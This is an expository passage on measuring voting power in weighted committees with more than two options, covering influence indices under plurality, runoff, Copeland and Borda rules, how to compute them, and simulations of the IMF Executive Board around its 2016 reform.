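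| Copeland | 0.551, 0.551, 0.551 | 0.585, 0.585, 0.585 | 0.610, 0.610, 0.610 |

The plurality values are easy to check by hand. Only a member's favourite matters under plurality, so the index is the probability that changing that favourite changes the winner. If members 2 and 3 share a favourite, it gets at least 8 of the 14 votes and wins whatever member 1 does. If they have different favourites, member 1's favourite wins. They agree with probability $1/m$, so member 1's influence is $1 - 1/m$.

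Member 2 can matter only if members 1 and 3 have different favourites. In that case, member 3's favourite wins if member 2 backs it, and member 1's wins otherwise. When member 2 changes its favourite, the winner changes only if the old or the new one is also member 3's, which has probability $2/m$. Member 2's influence is therefore $\frac{2}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$, and the same argument applies to member 3. As the number of options grows, the two smaller members become less likely to agree, and member 1 comes ever closer to being a dictator.

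Member 3 does better with a runoff. If members 1 and 2 have different favourites, the winner is whichever of the two member 3 prefers, because that option either already has a majority with member 3's votes or gets one in the runoff. With more options, members 1 and 2 are more likely to disagree. But a change in member 3's ranking is also less likely to reverse its preference between their favourites, compared with the chance that a change in a dictator's ranking changes the winner. These two effects cancel exactly, so member 3's influence is 0.5 for any number of options.

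For any division of votes among three members choosing from three or four options, the largest member has at least as much influence under plurality as under Copeland or a runoff, while the other two have at least as much under Copeland or a runoff as under plurality.

Some members have no influence until there is a third option. Suppose four members have 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes. The smallest member can never change a majority vote on two options, because the others cannot split 6 to 6. With three options and plurality voting, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021) put its influence at 0.074 in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*. This influence comes entirely from ties. If the three larger members back different options, the smallest can bring the second option level with the first at 5 votes each, and the tie goes to the option that comes first alphabetically.

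### Why the members stay equal under Copeland

Copeland's rule depends only on which option wins each pairwise vote. In the 6-5-3 committee, any two members can outvote the third, so every pairwise vote, and therefore the committee's choice, is the same as if each member had one vote, however many options there are. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2017) proved in *Weighted Committee Games* that if two divisions of the votes are equivalent for majority decisions between two options, they are equivalent under Copeland for any number of options. Even members with 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes would therefore all have the same influence.

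Borda multiplies the points each member gives an option by that member's number of votes. If member 1 ranks a one place above b, a's lead over b grows by six points, but if member 3 does so, it grows by only three. The distance between two options in a member's ranking also matters. Suppose a member with 60 percent of the votes ranks abc, and everyone else ranks bca. For every 100 votes, a gets $60 \cdot 2 = 120$ points, while b gets $60 \cdot 1 + 40 \cdot 2 = 140$ and wins. A member with a majority of the votes is a dictator under plurality, Copeland or a runoff, but under Borda a dictator needs more than two thirds of the votes with three options, and more than $(m-1)/m$ with $m$ options.

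Because of this, small shifts in votes are much more likely to matter under Borda. Kurz and colleagues counted how many different committees three members can form, treating two committees as the same if relabelling the members makes them always choose the same winner. With three options, there are 4 committees under Copeland, 6 under plurality and 51 under Borda. With four options, the numbers for Copeland and plurality do not change, but the number for Borda rises to 505, and it keeps growing without limit as options are added.

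Some scoring rules are more sensitive than Borda. These rules give a favourite 1 point, a second choice $s$ points and a last choice none, so $s = 0$ is plurality and $s = 1/2$ is Borda. Mayer and Napel (2021), in *Weighted Scoring Committees*, found up to 163 different committees for values of $s$ between 0 and 1/2, and up to 229 for values between 1/2 and 1.

Members can still have unequal influence under pairwise voting. Majorities can form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The Schulze rule, which some open-source software communities use, resolves cycles based on the size of the majorities, which depends on how many votes each member has. In the earlier version of their paper, Kurz and colleagues calculated influences of 0.597, 0.528 and 0.528 for the 6-5-3 committee under this rule, so the largest member has a small advantage.

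### How closely influence follows vote share

Citizens and shareholders can look up vote shares, but few of them will calculate influence. Kurz and colleagues therefore call a voting rule transparent if the two are close. They normalise the members' influence and add up the gaps between these values and the vote shares $s_i$:

$$d = \sum_{i} \left| s_i - \frac{I_i}{\sum_j I_j} \right|.$$

For the 6-5-3 committee with three options, the shares and distances, in percent, are:

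| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 42.9 | 35.7 | 21.4 | |
| Influence under Borda | 41.5 | 36.4 | 22.0 | 2.66 |
| Influence under plurality | 42.9 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 14.29 |
| Influence under either runoff | 34.5 | 34.5 | 31.0 | 19.21 |
| Influence under Copeland | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 23.81 |

Under plurality, member 1's share of the influence happens to equal its vote share, but member 2 gains no influence from having two more votes than member 3. Kurz and colleagues repeated the comparison for all possible divisions of votes among three members, with three and four options, and Borda brought influence shares closest to vote shares in most cases. The rules sometimes tie. For example, if all members have equal votes, the distance is zero under every rule.

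The distance uses normalised values, so it does not show how much influence any member has. A committee may also not want a close match. If every small shift in votes affects decisions, shareholders have more reason to buy votes and party leaders to court defectors.

Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025), in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, measured a member's success by how often their favourite wins and by how high the winner stands on average in their ranking. If all members have equal votes, plurality is best by the first measure and Borda by the second. For the ten largest shareholders of each company in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, Borda again gave the closest link between votes and success.

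They also found that the ordinary two-option indices predicted the larger shareholders' advantage in success surprisingly well. The 6-5-3 example may therefore make those indices seem more misleading than they are in larger bodies, although predicting success is not the same as measuring influence.

### Other extensions of the Penrose-Banzhaf index

Kurz and colleagues mention two ways to extend the Penrose-Banzhaf index other than counting swings, both of which also reduce to it when there are two options. The first counts a profile once if the member could change the winner by changing their ranking. The second counts how many other options the member could make win. In the Borda example with rankings bca, abc and cba, the first method treats members 1 and 2 alike, since both can change the winner. The second gives member 1 a higher count, because member 1 can make either a or c win and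 member 2 can make only c win.

The choice of measure can make a large difference. In the 6-5-3 committee under plurality with three options, each member can change the winner exactly when the other two have different favourites, which happens two thirds of the time. A measure based only on whether a member can change the winner therefore gives all three members 0.667 and does not show member 1's advantage. When member 1 can change the winner, it can make any of the three options win, whereas members 2 and 3 can choose between only two. Counting these options, again scaled so that a dictator scores one, gives 0.667, 0.333 and 0.333, which is more unequal than the influence index's 0.667, 0.444 and 0.444.

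The first alternative emphasises how often a member has any say, the second how wide its choice is, and the influence index how much the outcome responds when the member changes its mind. Kurz and colleagues do not argue that their index is the only correct one, and they quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote that "different solution concepts are like different indicators of an economy".

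In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) develop an idea close to the second alternative. They define a person's *menu* as the set of outcomes the person can bring about by reporting different preferences, given what everyone else reports. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive member has two outcomes on its menu and any other member has one, so the expected size of the menu is one plus the probability of being decisive. The approach also covers decisions other than votes, such as assigning one object to each person, where one can distinguish people's freedom to choose their own object from their power over what others get.

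### The conditions that single out the index

Kurz and colleagues also proved that the unscaled index $\hat I_i$ is the only index that meets two conditions. The first is that it *distributes the swings*: the members' values add up to the total number of swings divided by the number of ways to combine a profile with one changed ranking. In the 6-5-3 committee under Borda, there are $588 + 516 + 312 = 1{,}416$ swings and $216 \cdot 5 = 1{,}080$ such combinations, so the values must add up to 1.311, however they are divided among the members.

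The second condition is that the index *admits an average potential*. It must be possible to give every committee a number, its potential, so that a member's influence equals the average fall in potential when that member's ranking is fixed. The member's votes still count, and the average is over all the rankings the member could be fixed at.

If member 3's ranking is fixed, only members 1 and 2 can have swings, and the average potential over the six possible fixed rankings is $(588+516)/1{,}080 = 1.022$. The full committee's potential is 1.311. The difference, $312/1{,}080 = 0.289$, equals member 3's probability of a swing.

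No other index works, because the two conditions determine each member's influence. The potential is zero for a committee in which every ranking is frozen. If one member is then free to change its ranking, the conditions determine the new potential. They do the same as each further member is freed, up to the full committee, and these potentials determine each member's influence. The scaled index $I_i$ has the same property if the required total is multiplied by the same constant.

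The theorem rules out other ways of dividing up the swings, such as sharing them equally or in proportion to votes. It is a much weaker argument against counting the options a member can make win, because the first condition already assumes that the index should divide swings.

### Does every swing show influence?

With three or more options, a member can change the winner in a way it would not want. Suppose members with 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes rank three options abc, bac, cba and bca, and the committee uses instant runoff. On the first count, a has 5 votes, b has 6 and c has 3. Option c drops out, its votes pass to b, and b wins by 9 to 5.

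If the smallest member now moves c to the top, so that its ranking is cba, the first count is 5 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c. This time b drops out and its votes pass to a. Moving c up therefore elects a, the member's last choice, by 9 to 5.

*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) uses the term "indirect pivotality" for this kind of effect, in which a ballot matters because it changes which option drops out. The influence index counts it as a swing like any other.

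Sher (2018), in *Freedom and Voting Power*, objects to measuring power in this way when there are several candidates. A voter does not know how the others will vote, so each possible ballot amounts to a lottery that gives every candidate some chance of winning. For Sher, a voter's power is the freedom to choose among these lotteries. Suppose that switching from one ballot to another often changes the winner, from a to b in half of these cases and from b to a in the other half. The voter is often decisive, but each candidate's chance of winning is the same under both ballots, so the choice between them adds nothing to the voter's freedom.

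Sher concludes that the probability of being decisive is only an upper bound on voting power in such elections. The problem does not arise with two options and an ordinary majority rule, because voting for an option can never make it lose.

The objection seems right if influence means the ability to steer the result. The index measures how sensitive the result is to a member's vote, and a member can score high without being able to predict what changing its vote will do. This probably matters least for plurality, where giving an option more votes can only help it. For instant runoff, the index is more safely read as an upper limit on a member's power to get a particular result.

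### The assumption of sincere voting

All these calculations assume that members vote sincerely, in line with their true rankings. Suppose the members of the 6-5-3 committee rank the options abc, bca and cba and use plurality. If they vote sincerely, a wins with 6 votes, although the other two members rank it last. But if member 3 votes for b instead, b wins by 8 to 6, and member 3 gets its second choice rather than its third.

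If members 2 and 3 often did this, member 1's favourite would no longer win every time their favourites differed. The plurality values of 0.667, 0.750 and 0.800 for three, four and five options would then overstate member 1's influence, since they depend on the smaller members splitting their votes.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a member can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking under any rule that always picks a single winner, if at least three options can win and there is no dictator. Basteck and Lojkine avoid this problem by considering only rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting, but this excludes all five rules here unless one member is a dictator.

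One could in principle calculate the index for strategic voters, but one would first have to work out, for every profile, how members would vote if each took the others' strategies into account. Kurz and colleagues left this aside because it is generally very difficult.

Under Copeland, the same ballots, honest or not, produce the same winner whether the members have 6, 5 and 3 votes or one vote each. The three members therefore also have the same opportunities to vote strategically. The value of 0.551 is less secure, because it assumes that all rankings are equally likely to appear on the ballots. This assumption is hard to defend once members adjust their ballots to how they expect the others to vote, as directors who have spent weeks discussing the candidates could easily do.

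## Calculating the index: exact counting and simulation

The influence index is an average over all preference profiles, and for a small committee a computer can go through every one. Three members ranking five options have $120^3$, or 1.7 million, profiles, and Kurz and colleagues worked out such cases on a standard desktop computer. The IMF's Executive Board, which had 24 directors at the time of its 2016 reform, is much too large for this. If each director ranks three candidates, there are $6^{24}$ profiles, more than $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. Going through them at a billion per second would take 150 years, even without testing any changed rankings. In *Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director*, Mayer and Napel (2020) drew 50 million random profiles instead.

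The calculation is much easier when members can only vote yes or no. The 24 directors can produce only 16.8 million patterns of yes and no votes, and *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (Leech, 2002) found that listing every pattern is practical for up to about 30 members. The Board of Governors had 188 members in 2016, which gives $2^{188}$, or about $3.9 \times 10^{56}$, patterns. No computer can list that many, but there are ways to count them without listing each one.

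### Counting by vote totals

Whether a member is decisive depends on how many yes votes the others cast, not on who casts them. It is therefore enough to know how many coalitions have each total. *Dynamic programming* builds up these numbers by adding one member at a time. If $c(x)$ coalitions of the members so far have $x$ votes, then adding a member with $w$ votes gives

$$c_{\text{new}}(x) = c(x) + c(x-w),$$

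because a coalition with $x$ votes either leaves out the new member or had $x-w$ votes before the new member joined.

For the EEC Council of 1958 to 1972, the counts develop like this:

| Member added | 0 votes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West Germany (4) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy (4) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
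| Belgium (2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Netherlands (2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row covers everyone except Luxembourg. No coalition in that row has 11 votes, so Luxembourg is never decisive at a threshold of 12. Adding Luxembourg's single vote to each of these coalitions forms another coalition with an odd total, so the full count is 6 coalitions with 10 votes, 6 with 11, 4 with 12, and so on.

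For the other members, one could repeat the whole count with each of them left out in turn. It is quicker to remove a member from the finished count by running the formula backwards:

$$c_{-i}(x) = c(x) - c_{-i}(x-w_i).$$

Belgium is decisive when the other members cast 10 or 11 votes in favour. Of the 6 coalitions with 10 votes, 3 include Belgium, which leaves 3 without it. The counts are the same for 11 votes. Belgium is therefore decisive in 6 of the 32 patterns of the other members' votes, so its Penrose-Banzhaf index is 0.1875. France is decisive when the others cast 8 to 11 votes in favour, which happens in 10 of the 32 patterns, so its index is 0.3125.

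This saves little work with six members, but it makes the calculation possible with 188. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) applies the method to the Board of Governors, whose members had about 3.6 million votes in total, so the table needs at most about 3.6 million columns, however many coalitions there are. On a 2.6 GHz processor with 8 GB of memory, calculating the Penrose-Banzhaf indices of all 188 members at the 85 percent threshold took less than 3 seconds. The Shapley-Shubik indices took just under 7 minutes, because their formula weights coalitions by size and the program therefore has to count them by size as well as by votes.

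Much of the speed came from counting down from the full committee rather than up from the empty one. At an 85 percent threshold, only the top 15 percent of totals then matter, which cut the time for the first count from 4.73 seconds to 0.67. The numbers also become too long for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The number of winning coalitions, for example, has 52 digits. Kurz stored only the remainders after division by three large primes, which are enough to reconstruct the exact numbers. This was about six times as fast as using general-purpose software for long numbers. He estimated that for an IMF with 1,000 members, calculating the Penrose-Banzhaf indices would take about 8 minutes and the Shapley-Shubik indices four days.

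Calculating either index is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every committee. Dynamic programming is fast for the IMF because it groups coalitions by their total votes, and there are only a few million possible totals, compared with $10^{56}$ coalitions. If members had 50-digit numbers of votes and hardly any two coalitions had the same total, the table of totals would be almost as long as the list of coalitions.

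### Other methods for two options

The same counts come from multiplying out a polynomial, known as a *generating function*. For the EEC Council it is

$$(1+x^4)^3(1+x^2)^2(1+x),$$

with one factor $1+x^w$ for each member with $w$ votes. The coefficient of $x^{12}$ in the result is 4, the number of coalitions with 12 votes. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used generating functions for the US Electoral College, treating it as a game with 51 players. They had estimated the indices by simulation in 1960, and the exact results in *Values of Large Games, VI* (Mann and Shapley, 1962) confirmed that the College systematically favours the larger states.

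Kurz considers generating functions and dynamic programming almost the same method, except that computer algebra software stores only the totals that occur, which helps if there are few of them. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, found a faster way to multiply the polynomials. For $n$ members and a threshold of $t$ votes, the work for all Penrose-Banzhaf indices grows like $n + t \log t$ rather than $nt$. With 191 members and a threshold of several million votes, that could reduce the work to roughly a ninth, although such formulas ignore constant factors, which may be large.

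*Binary decision diagrams* suit rules with several conditions, such as a majority of votes together with a majority of members. A program takes the members in turn, branches on each one's vote, and merges two branches if the remaining votes would always lead to the same result in both. In the EEC Council, the branch where France votes yes and West Germany votes no can merge with the branch where they vote the other way round, since both have 4 votes in favour. Petróczy used such software to calculate exact Penrose-Banzhaf indices for all 191 IMF members at many thresholds.

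Guillermo Owen's *multilinear extension*, from 1972, yields both classical indices from a single formula, which gives the probability that a proposal passes if each member votes yes with its own probability. For the 6-5-3 committee under simple majority, this is

$$f = p_A p_B + p_A p_C + p_B p_C - 2p_A p_B p_C.$$

The slope of $f$ with respect to $p_A$ is $p_B + p_C - 2p_B p_C$, which is the probability that A is decisive. Setting $p_B$ and $p_C$ to one half gives A's Penrose-Banzhaf index of 1/2, and averaging the slope over a common $p$ gives its Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. The exact polynomial quickly becomes unmanageable as members are added, and Leech mentions a study in which it failed with only 19.

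Owen therefore also proposed an approximation. If many members vote independently, their total yes votes roughly follow a normal distribution, so

$$\psi_i \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-w_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu_i$ is half of the other members' votes, and $\sigma_i^2$ is a quarter of the sum of their squares. This takes almost no computing time, but it works badly if one member is very large. Leech tested it on an IMF with 178 members in which the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes. It overestimated Japan's Penrose-Banzhaf index by 35 percent. The United States votes as a block, so the total tends to be either well above or well below the middle, and a single bell curve does not fit. The error for the United States itself was less than 1 percent, because its own votes are not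 part of the total that matters for its index.

Leech solves this by listing every voting pattern of the $m$ largest members and using the normal approximation only for the rest. The error for Japan fell to 3.5 percent when only the United States was treated separately, to about 0.4 percent with the five largest members, and to a negligible level with ten. The Shapley-Shubik indices were never off by more than 2 percent, even with $m=0$. Kurz's method is fast enough to make such approximations unnecessary for the IMF, but they remain useful for companies with many thousands of shareholders and a very large number of shares.

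### An exact count for plurality

With three options, a list of yes-vote totals is no longer enough. The Copeland rule, for example, compares a with b, a with c, and b with c, so a table would need a cell for every combination of three vote totals. With 5 million votes, the table could have more than $10^{20}$ cells, more than the number of profiles.

Plurality is much simpler because only the directors' favourites matter. Each favourite comes first in two of the six rankings, so $2^{24}$ different profiles share the same list of favourites, and the count falls from $6^{24}$ to

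$$3^{24} = 282{,}429{,}536{,}481,$$

or about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$. A program that could find a billion winners per second would need less than five minutes to try every list. For any one director, it could take each list of the other 23 favourites and see who wins with each of that director's three possible favourites. This also comes to $3^{24}$ winners, so exact influence values for all 24 directors would take less than two hours. Kurz and colleagues simulated plurality together with the other rules, for which this shortcut does not work because they use more than the directors' favourites.

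### The simulation, step by step

A *Monte Carlo simulation* replaces the average over all profiles with an average over a random sample. For the Executive Board and three candidates, it goes as follows:

1. Give each director its number of votes, and choose the voting rule and a way to break ties.
2. Draw one of the six rankings for each director, independently and with equal probability.
3. Find the winner.
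4. Replace one director's ranking with one of the other five, chosen at random, and find the winner again.
5. Record 1 if the winner has changed and 0 if it has not. Restore the director's original ranking and do the same for every other director.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. A director's share of ones estimates its probability of a swing, and dividing this by 4/5 gives its influence index.

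The 6-5-3 committee under Borda is a good test for such a program, because its exact influence values are already known.

Drawing a new profile for each director would be wasteful, because the same profile can be used to test them all. *InfluenceNet* (2025) likewise uses each random coalition to test every member when it estimates the ordinary Penrose-Banzhaf index. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reduces computation further for a problem in which the "members" are data points used to train a classifier. It derives all their contributions at once from one shared coalition, instead of evaluating each separately.

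### How many draws are enough

Suppose the true probability of a swing is $p$ and the simulation uses $N$ independent profiles. In 95 percent of such simulations, the estimate will be within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

of $p$. For a probability near one half and 50 million draws, this margin is 0.00014. Mayer and Napel, who used that many, accordingly treat differences in the first three decimal places of their results as significant. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws.

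Comparing two estimates is harder, since both contain errors. Kurz and colleagues put Japan's influence under plurality at 0.1986 before the reform and 0.1989 after it, and this was the only difference their simulation could not establish. An influence of about 0.2 corresponds to a swing probability of 0.16. With separate draws for the two values and one random change per profile, a difference of $d$ in influence reaches the 95 percent level if each value has

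$$N = \frac{2 \cdot 0.16 \cdot 0.84}{(4/5)^2}\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

draws. For $d = 0.0003$, that is about 18 million. Even then, a true difference of 0.0003 would have only an even chance of showing up as significant, because the estimated difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 37 million draws per value.

For plurality, the simulation needs fewer draws if it always changes the director's favourite. One in five random changes swaps only the second and third choices, which never affects a plurality winner. Leaving out these changes lets the simulation estimate the influence of 0.2 directly and reduces the number of draws from 18 million to 14 million. The exact count over $3^{24}$ lists would have no sampling error and would show whether Japan's small gain is real.

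Simulation needs far more draws when the event being estimated is rare. With Kurz's 2016 vote weights and an 85 percent threshold, only about one in 87,000 random voting patterns in the Board of Governors passes a proposal. A simulation would need about 1.7 billion draws to estimate even the United States' Penrose-Banzhaf index to within 1 percent of its value, whereas the exact calculation takes seconds.

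### Using the same draws before and after a reform

Using the same random draws for the old and new votes removes most of the random error from the comparison. For each profile, the program finds the winner with the old votes and with the new votes, then makes the same change to the same director's ranking in both cases. A profile in which the director matters a great deal usually raises both estimates, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

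Suppose that, in a million draws, a director has 160,000 swings before a reform and 160,300 after it. If the two counts come from separate draws, the difference of 300 has a standard error of about 518, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose both counts come from the same draws, with 150,000 swings occurring under both sets of votes, 10,000 only under the old votes and 10,300 only under the new. The shared swings cancel, so the standard error depends only on the other 20,300 and falls to about 142. The difference of 300 is then just significant at the 95 percent level.

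In general, the variance of the estimated difference in swing probability with shared draws is about $D/N$, where $D$ is the share of draws with a swing under one set of votes but not the other. With separate draws, it is about $2p(1-p)/N$. In this example, sharing the draws gives the same precision as using 13 times as many separate ones. The gain is greatest for small reforms, which change few outcomes and are also the hardest to measure. Sharing draws requires the same directors before and after the reform. If countries have moved between groups, it is no longer clear which director's ranking should stay the same.

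The same method can be used to compare voting rules. One can find the plurality, runoff and Copeland winners for each profile and count the cases where a director has a swing under one rule but not another.

### Recent work on sampling

Much of the recent research on estimating power indices comes from machine learning, where the "players" may be the features a model uses or the data it learned from, and evaluating a single coalition can take a lot of computation. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) proposes fitting a simpler model to the game, calculating that model's indices exactly, and using random draws only to estimate how far they are from the true ones. In tests with 10 to 640 evaluations per player, a version based on decision trees could reduce the error by several orders of magnitude compared with a leading earlier method,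 provided there were enough samples and the trees fitted the game well.

A similar correction could help with the Executive Board. The exact plurality values can be calculated, so one could simulate plurality and a runoff on the same profiles and measure the error in the plurality estimates. If the draws overstate a director's plurality influence by 0.0002, they probably overstate the director's runoff influence too, and one can adjust the runoff estimate for this. How much this helps depends on how often the two rules produce swings in the same draws.

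How one draws the coalitions also matters. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives the variance of estimates of the joint effect of $s$ players beyond their separate contributions. If one draws coalitions in proportion to their weight in the index, the variance contains a factor of $4^s$, so the joint effect of two players is much harder to estimate than the effect of one.

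In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) use generating functions to calculate exact Banzhaf and Shapley values for groups of classifiers that choose among three or more labels by plurality. The amount of computation grows only as a low power of the number of classifiers. But each classifier has one vote, and the authors call an extension to weighted votes "non-trivial". Their values measure how much adding a classifier raises the chance that the correct label wins, with the votes fixed and the set of participating classifiers varying. The influence index instead averages over all possible votes, so it would give the same value to every classifier with one vote.

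### Errors that more draws do not remove

More draws reduce sampling error but don't correct errors in the inputs. Even Kurz's exact results depend on the votes he entered. He took the 2016 figures from the IMF's website on 17 February, when many members had not yet paid for their quota increases and the United States temporarily had 23.3 percent of the votes.

The distribution of preferences in step 2 is a more fundamental problem. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that real committees almost certainly do not follow impartial culture, and Mayer and Napel warn that their results do not predict which directors will succeed. The 95 percent margins measure only how close a simulation is to the exact answer under impartial culture, so they do not show how much a director's influence would differ if preferences followed some other pattern.

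The choice of distribution can matter far more than the number of draws. In the earlier committee of one large member and 100 small ones, changing the distribution lowered the large member's probability of being decisive from about 99 percent to just under 25 percent. With 50 million draws, the margin of error would be at most 0.00012 under either assumption, and more draws would not narrow the gap between the two probabilities.

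## Simulations of the IMF Executive Board before and after the 2016 reform

On 20 January 2016, six days before the 14th review came into force, the Executive Board began selecting the Fund's next Managing Director, who heads the staff and chairs the Board. The reform was about to change the votes that directors use to make this choice. They may have to choose among three candidates, so an index designed for two options is not enough.

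### How the Board chooses a Managing Director

Any governor or executive director may nominate a candidate. If there are more than three candidates, the directors draw up a shortlist of three by indicating whom they support, "taking into account the Fund's weighted voting system". They then meet the candidates and select one. The IMF (2016) said that the Board aimed for consensus but could also decide "by a majority of the votes cast".

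The IMF (2011) announced this procedure in May 2011, before the 2016 reform, although Kurz and colleagues describe it as a change that came with the reform. The IMF (2024) repeated the same steps for the most recent selection. Because the procedure stayed the same when the votes changed, the periods before and after the reform are easier to compare.

None of the three announcements explains what happens if three candidates split the votes and none gets more than half. Kurz and colleagues asked the IMF, which did not specify a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *A New Director for the International Monetary Fund* interprets the requirement as a 50 percent majority. But the British also call a plurality a "relative majority", so Kurz and colleagues considered three possible rules: plurality, plurality with a runoff, and Copeland.

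Mayer and Napel give an example of how much this could matter. Suppose the directors for the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, and the groups that include India and Canada support candidate a, who gets 28.91 percent of the votes. The directors for Japan, Germany, France and six groups support b, who gets 40.43 percent, and the remaining directors support c, who gets 30.66 percent.

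Under plurality, b wins. In a runoff between b and c, the directors who supported a decide the result. If the United States prefers b, b wins. If it prefers c, c needs only one more of a's larger supporters. Adding India's group, for example, brings c to 50.17 percent. Under Copeland, a could win despite coming last in the first count. If all the other directors rank a second, a beats b by about 60 to 40 and c by about 69 to 31. The same first choices can therefore elect any of the three, depending on the rule and on how the directors rank the other candidates.

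### The Board in the simulation

Kurz and colleagues simulated a Board of 24 directors choosing among three candidates. Seven directors represent a single country: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The other 17 represent groups made up of the remaining 182 members. The simulation assumes impartial culture and sincere voting.

The shares after the reform are the same as those of Mayer and Napel, who calculated them from the basic votes and the quotas agreed in the 14th review. This avoids the distortion in Kurz's figures from February 2016, when some members had not yet paid for their quota increases.

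Countries sometimes move from one group to another, as Uzbekistan, Syria and Libya did in 2018. Kurz and colleagues used the groups of December 2018 for both sets of votes, so a director's share changes only because quotas and basic votes changed. The drawback is that the "before" figures measure influence on a Board that never met, with the 2018 groups and the old votes.

### Votes and influence before and after the reform

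The following table shows the results under plurality for nine of the 24 directors. "Italy's group" means the group in which Italy is the largest member. The percentage changes are calculated from the published shares and influence values.

| Director | Vote share before (%) | Vote share after (%) | Change (%) | Influence before | Influence after | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.72 | 16.47 | −1.5 | 0.7126 | 0.7030 | −1.3 |
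| Japan | 6.22 | 6.13 | −1.4 | 0.1986 | 0.1989 | none measurable |
| China | 3.80 | 6.07 | +59.7 | 0.1216 | 0.1967 | +61.8 |
| Netherlands' group | 6.56 | 5.41 | −17.5 | 0.2092 | 0.1755 | −16.1 |
| Germany | 5.80 | 5.31 | −8.4 | 0.1851 | 0.1720 | −7.1 |
| Italy's group | 4.22 | 4.12 | −2.4 | 0.1349 | 0.1337 | −0.9 |
| Brazil's group | 2.61 | 3.06 | +17.2 | 0.0835 | 0.0993 | +18.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.80 | 2.01 | −28.2 | 0.0896 | 0.0652 | −27.2 |
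| Argentina's group | 1.84 | 1.59 | −13.6 | 0.0587 | 0.0515 | −12.3 |

After the reform, the winner would change 70 percent of the time if the United States switched to a different favourite, about 20 percent of the time if China did, and 5 percent of the time if Argentina's group did.

China gained by far the most. Before the reform, it had less influence than Italy's group, and afterwards almost as much as Japan. The groups led by Russia, Turkey and Indonesia gained 12 or 13 percent, and those led by India, South Korea and Spain about 10 percent. Spain's group also includes Mexico, whose own vote share rose from 1.5 to 1.8 percent.

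The reform was meant to give emerging and developing countries more votes, but several of them, like Europe, lost influence over this choice. Saudi Arabia lost the largest proportion of its influence, and Argentina's group lost more than Germany. Of the two groups whose largest member is a sub-Saharan African country, South Africa's lost 8 percent of its influence, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo's gained 13 percent. Together, the two groups' vote share fell slightly, from 4.87 to 4.71 percent.

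The results are similar under the other two rules. China's influence rises by 59 percent under Copeland and 57 percent with a runoff, and Saudi Arabia's falls by 27 percent under both. Japan's also falls under both, but only by 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

For most directors, the change in vote share is a good guide to the change in influence. Under plurality, however, every director's influence rose more or fell less than their vote share. This is possible because the index values do not have to add up to a fixed total. The sum of all 24 values rose from 3.37 to 3.41, so the winner became slightly more sensitive to the directors' preferences overall.

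### Why 16.5 percent of the votes gives so much influence

When the values are normalised to add up to one, the United States has 20.6 percent of the influence under plurality, so a value of 0.70 does not mean 70 percent of all influence. Its share of the influence is larger than its 16.47 percent of the votes, while every other director has a smaller share of the influence than of the votes.

The United States has so much influence because the other 23 directors often leave the leading candidates close together. Consider the gap between a and b when only these 23 directors vote. Each of them is equally likely to support a, b or c, and so to widen the gap in a's favour by its vote share $w_j$, to change it by the same amount in b's favour, or to leave it as it is. The average gap is zero, and its standard deviation is

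$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{j} w_j^2}.$$

With the post-reform votes, the squares add up to about 341, so the standard deviation of the gap between the two candidates is about 15 percentage points. The United States can add 16.47 points to either candidate, which is more than a typical gap.

The first candidate's lead over the second is usually smaller still, averaging about 9 points if the vote totals roughly follow a normal distribution. The same approximation gives the United States an influence of about 0.72, close to the simulated 0.703. Its power in this election comes from having a large block of votes while the others are divided. It cannot veto the outcome, because the decision needs only a majority.

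The influence that the United States gets from its 16.47 percent of the votes depends on how the other votes are distributed. If one other director had more than half of the votes, the United States would have no influence. If 83 directors with about 1 percent each held the remaining votes, the standard deviation of the gap between two candidates would fall to between 7 and 8 points, and the United States would decide nearly every election. A reform can therefore change a member's influence without changing its share of the votes.

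For the other 23 directors, influence under plurality is almost exactly proportional to vote share. After the reform, each percentage point of the vote brings about 0.0324 of influence, whether the director has Japan's 6.13 percent or the 1.59 percent held by Argentina's group. A director with so few votes matters only if the leading candidates are nearly tied, and doubling its votes roughly doubles the number of near-ties it can reverse.

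The United States gets about 0.0427 per point. The other directors face the United States' block of 16.47 percent, which often pushes one candidate well ahead, whereas the largest block the United States faces is Japan's 6.13 percent.

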